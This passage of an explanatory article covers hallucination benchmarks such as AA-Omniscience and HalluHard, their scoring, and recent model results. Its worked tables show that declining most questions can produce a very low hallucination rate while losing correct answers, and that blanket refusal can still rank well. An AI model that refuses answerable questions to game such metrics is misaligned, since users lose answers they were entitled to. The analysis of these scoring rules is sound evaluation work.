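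The test gives no credit for a helpful expression of doubt. One example in the grading instructions is a reply that the model doesn't know who proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded as not attempted. When a model hedges, the test therefore treats uncertain questions much like unknown ones.

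### Low error rates from refusing too much

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and get 40 right. The first answers every question and gets 60 wrong. The second declines 45 and gets 15 wrong. Their accuracy is equal, but the second is more useful because it gives as many right answers with a quarter of the errors. The table adds two models that would also get 40 right if they answered every question, but that decline questions at random.

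| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | −20 |
| Declines 45 it would get wrong | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 25 |
| Declines 45 at random | 22 | 33 | 45 | 42% | −11 |
| Declines 95 at random | 2 | 3 | 95 | 3% | −1 |

A low hallucination rate is evidence of self-knowledge only if accuracy does not fall too. Declining at random requires no self-knowledge, but it cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 42%. The model that declines nearly every question has by far the lowest rate in the table, 3%, but it declines 38 of the 40 questions it could have answered correctly, and most of the answers it does give are wrong.

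A model can still raise its net score by refusing to answer, though less easily. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for errors. Answering would then break even when a model has a one in three chance of being right, rather than one in two.

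In March 2026, two of Google's models resembled the first imaginary pair. Artificial Analysis recorded an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The older model must therefore have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, and the newer one about 22%. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, whereas refusing questions at random would have removed many right answers too.

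In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. A model that small can't have known the answers to most of these specialist questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

### Current commercial models

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 43.

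OpenAI's progress came largely from fewer wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. Refusing at random would have lowered accuracy, so Astra probably declines mainly questions it would have got wrong. But Astra may also know more than its predecessor, in which case accuracy could have risen even if Astra declined some questions it would have got right.

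Anthropic's recent models have improved mainly by knowing more. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this primarily to higher accuracy. Its successor, Fable 5.1, attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It declined the other 6.6%, which is at most a fifth of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published. The figures in the table are published ones, except for all the shares of wrong answers, the net scores of GPT-5 and Fable 5, and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2, which are calculated from the published figures.

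| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nearly as high as GPT-5's, but Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about half as many questions. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so the rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably reflects a better model. The Claude results include a small contribution from other models, because Anthropic's system passes requests flagged as safety risks to a different Claude model.

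Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. The tiny LFM3-1.7B comes next at 8%, again showing that a low rate can reflect caution more than judgement.

The Gemini models know too much to be dismissed in this way without checking their accuracy, and the net scores set an upper limit on it. Fable 5.2, at different settings, takes the top three places, and the third-place score is 64, so neither Gemini model scored higher than that. At a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%. Both Gemini models therefore answered at least about 13 fewer questions per hundred correctly than Fable 5.2, but they gave at most four wrong answers per hundred, compared with about 12 for Fable 5.2.

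Which is preferable depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer lost three points, as it does at a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5.2's net score would fall from 67 to about 43, and a Gemini model that got at least half the questions right would beat it. But Fable might decline more questions if the prompt stated the higher penalty. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to measure that ability to adjust.

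Artificial Analysis has partly adopted their proposal by including errors in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam in which models give a confidence score but only right answers count.

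The combination can lower a very accurate model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 turned one refusal per hundred questions into a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. A component based on wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

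### Errors in longer conversations

Single questions with short answers leave out much of how people use these models, and search has made such questions much easier. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search already gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. For their own benchmark, they start 950 conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model reads each conversation and writes natural follow-up questions.

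In the first three areas, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge extracts individual claims, retrieves the full text of the cited sources, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time. In programming, the judge checks for invented software packages and functions.

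Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Search helped models more with finding real sources than with describing them accurately. Reasoning before answering also reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning did not necessarily reduce them further. Newer models may do better, since Opus 4.5 is several generations behind Fable 5.2.

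These percentages are shares of the claims a model makes, and they measure something different from AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. A model can lower its percentage by claiming less, and a true statement with the wrong source still counts against it. This probably raises the figure for models without search, because they have to recall their sources from memory. In a sample of ten responses, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was real, but only 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim.

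Hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to earlier errors carrying over, since the model receives the whole conversation each time and may build on a detail it invented. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat models they tested were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply, which may be one reason a model doesn't correct itself. A model that guesses once instead of declining may therefore make further errors on questions it would have handled better in a new conversation.
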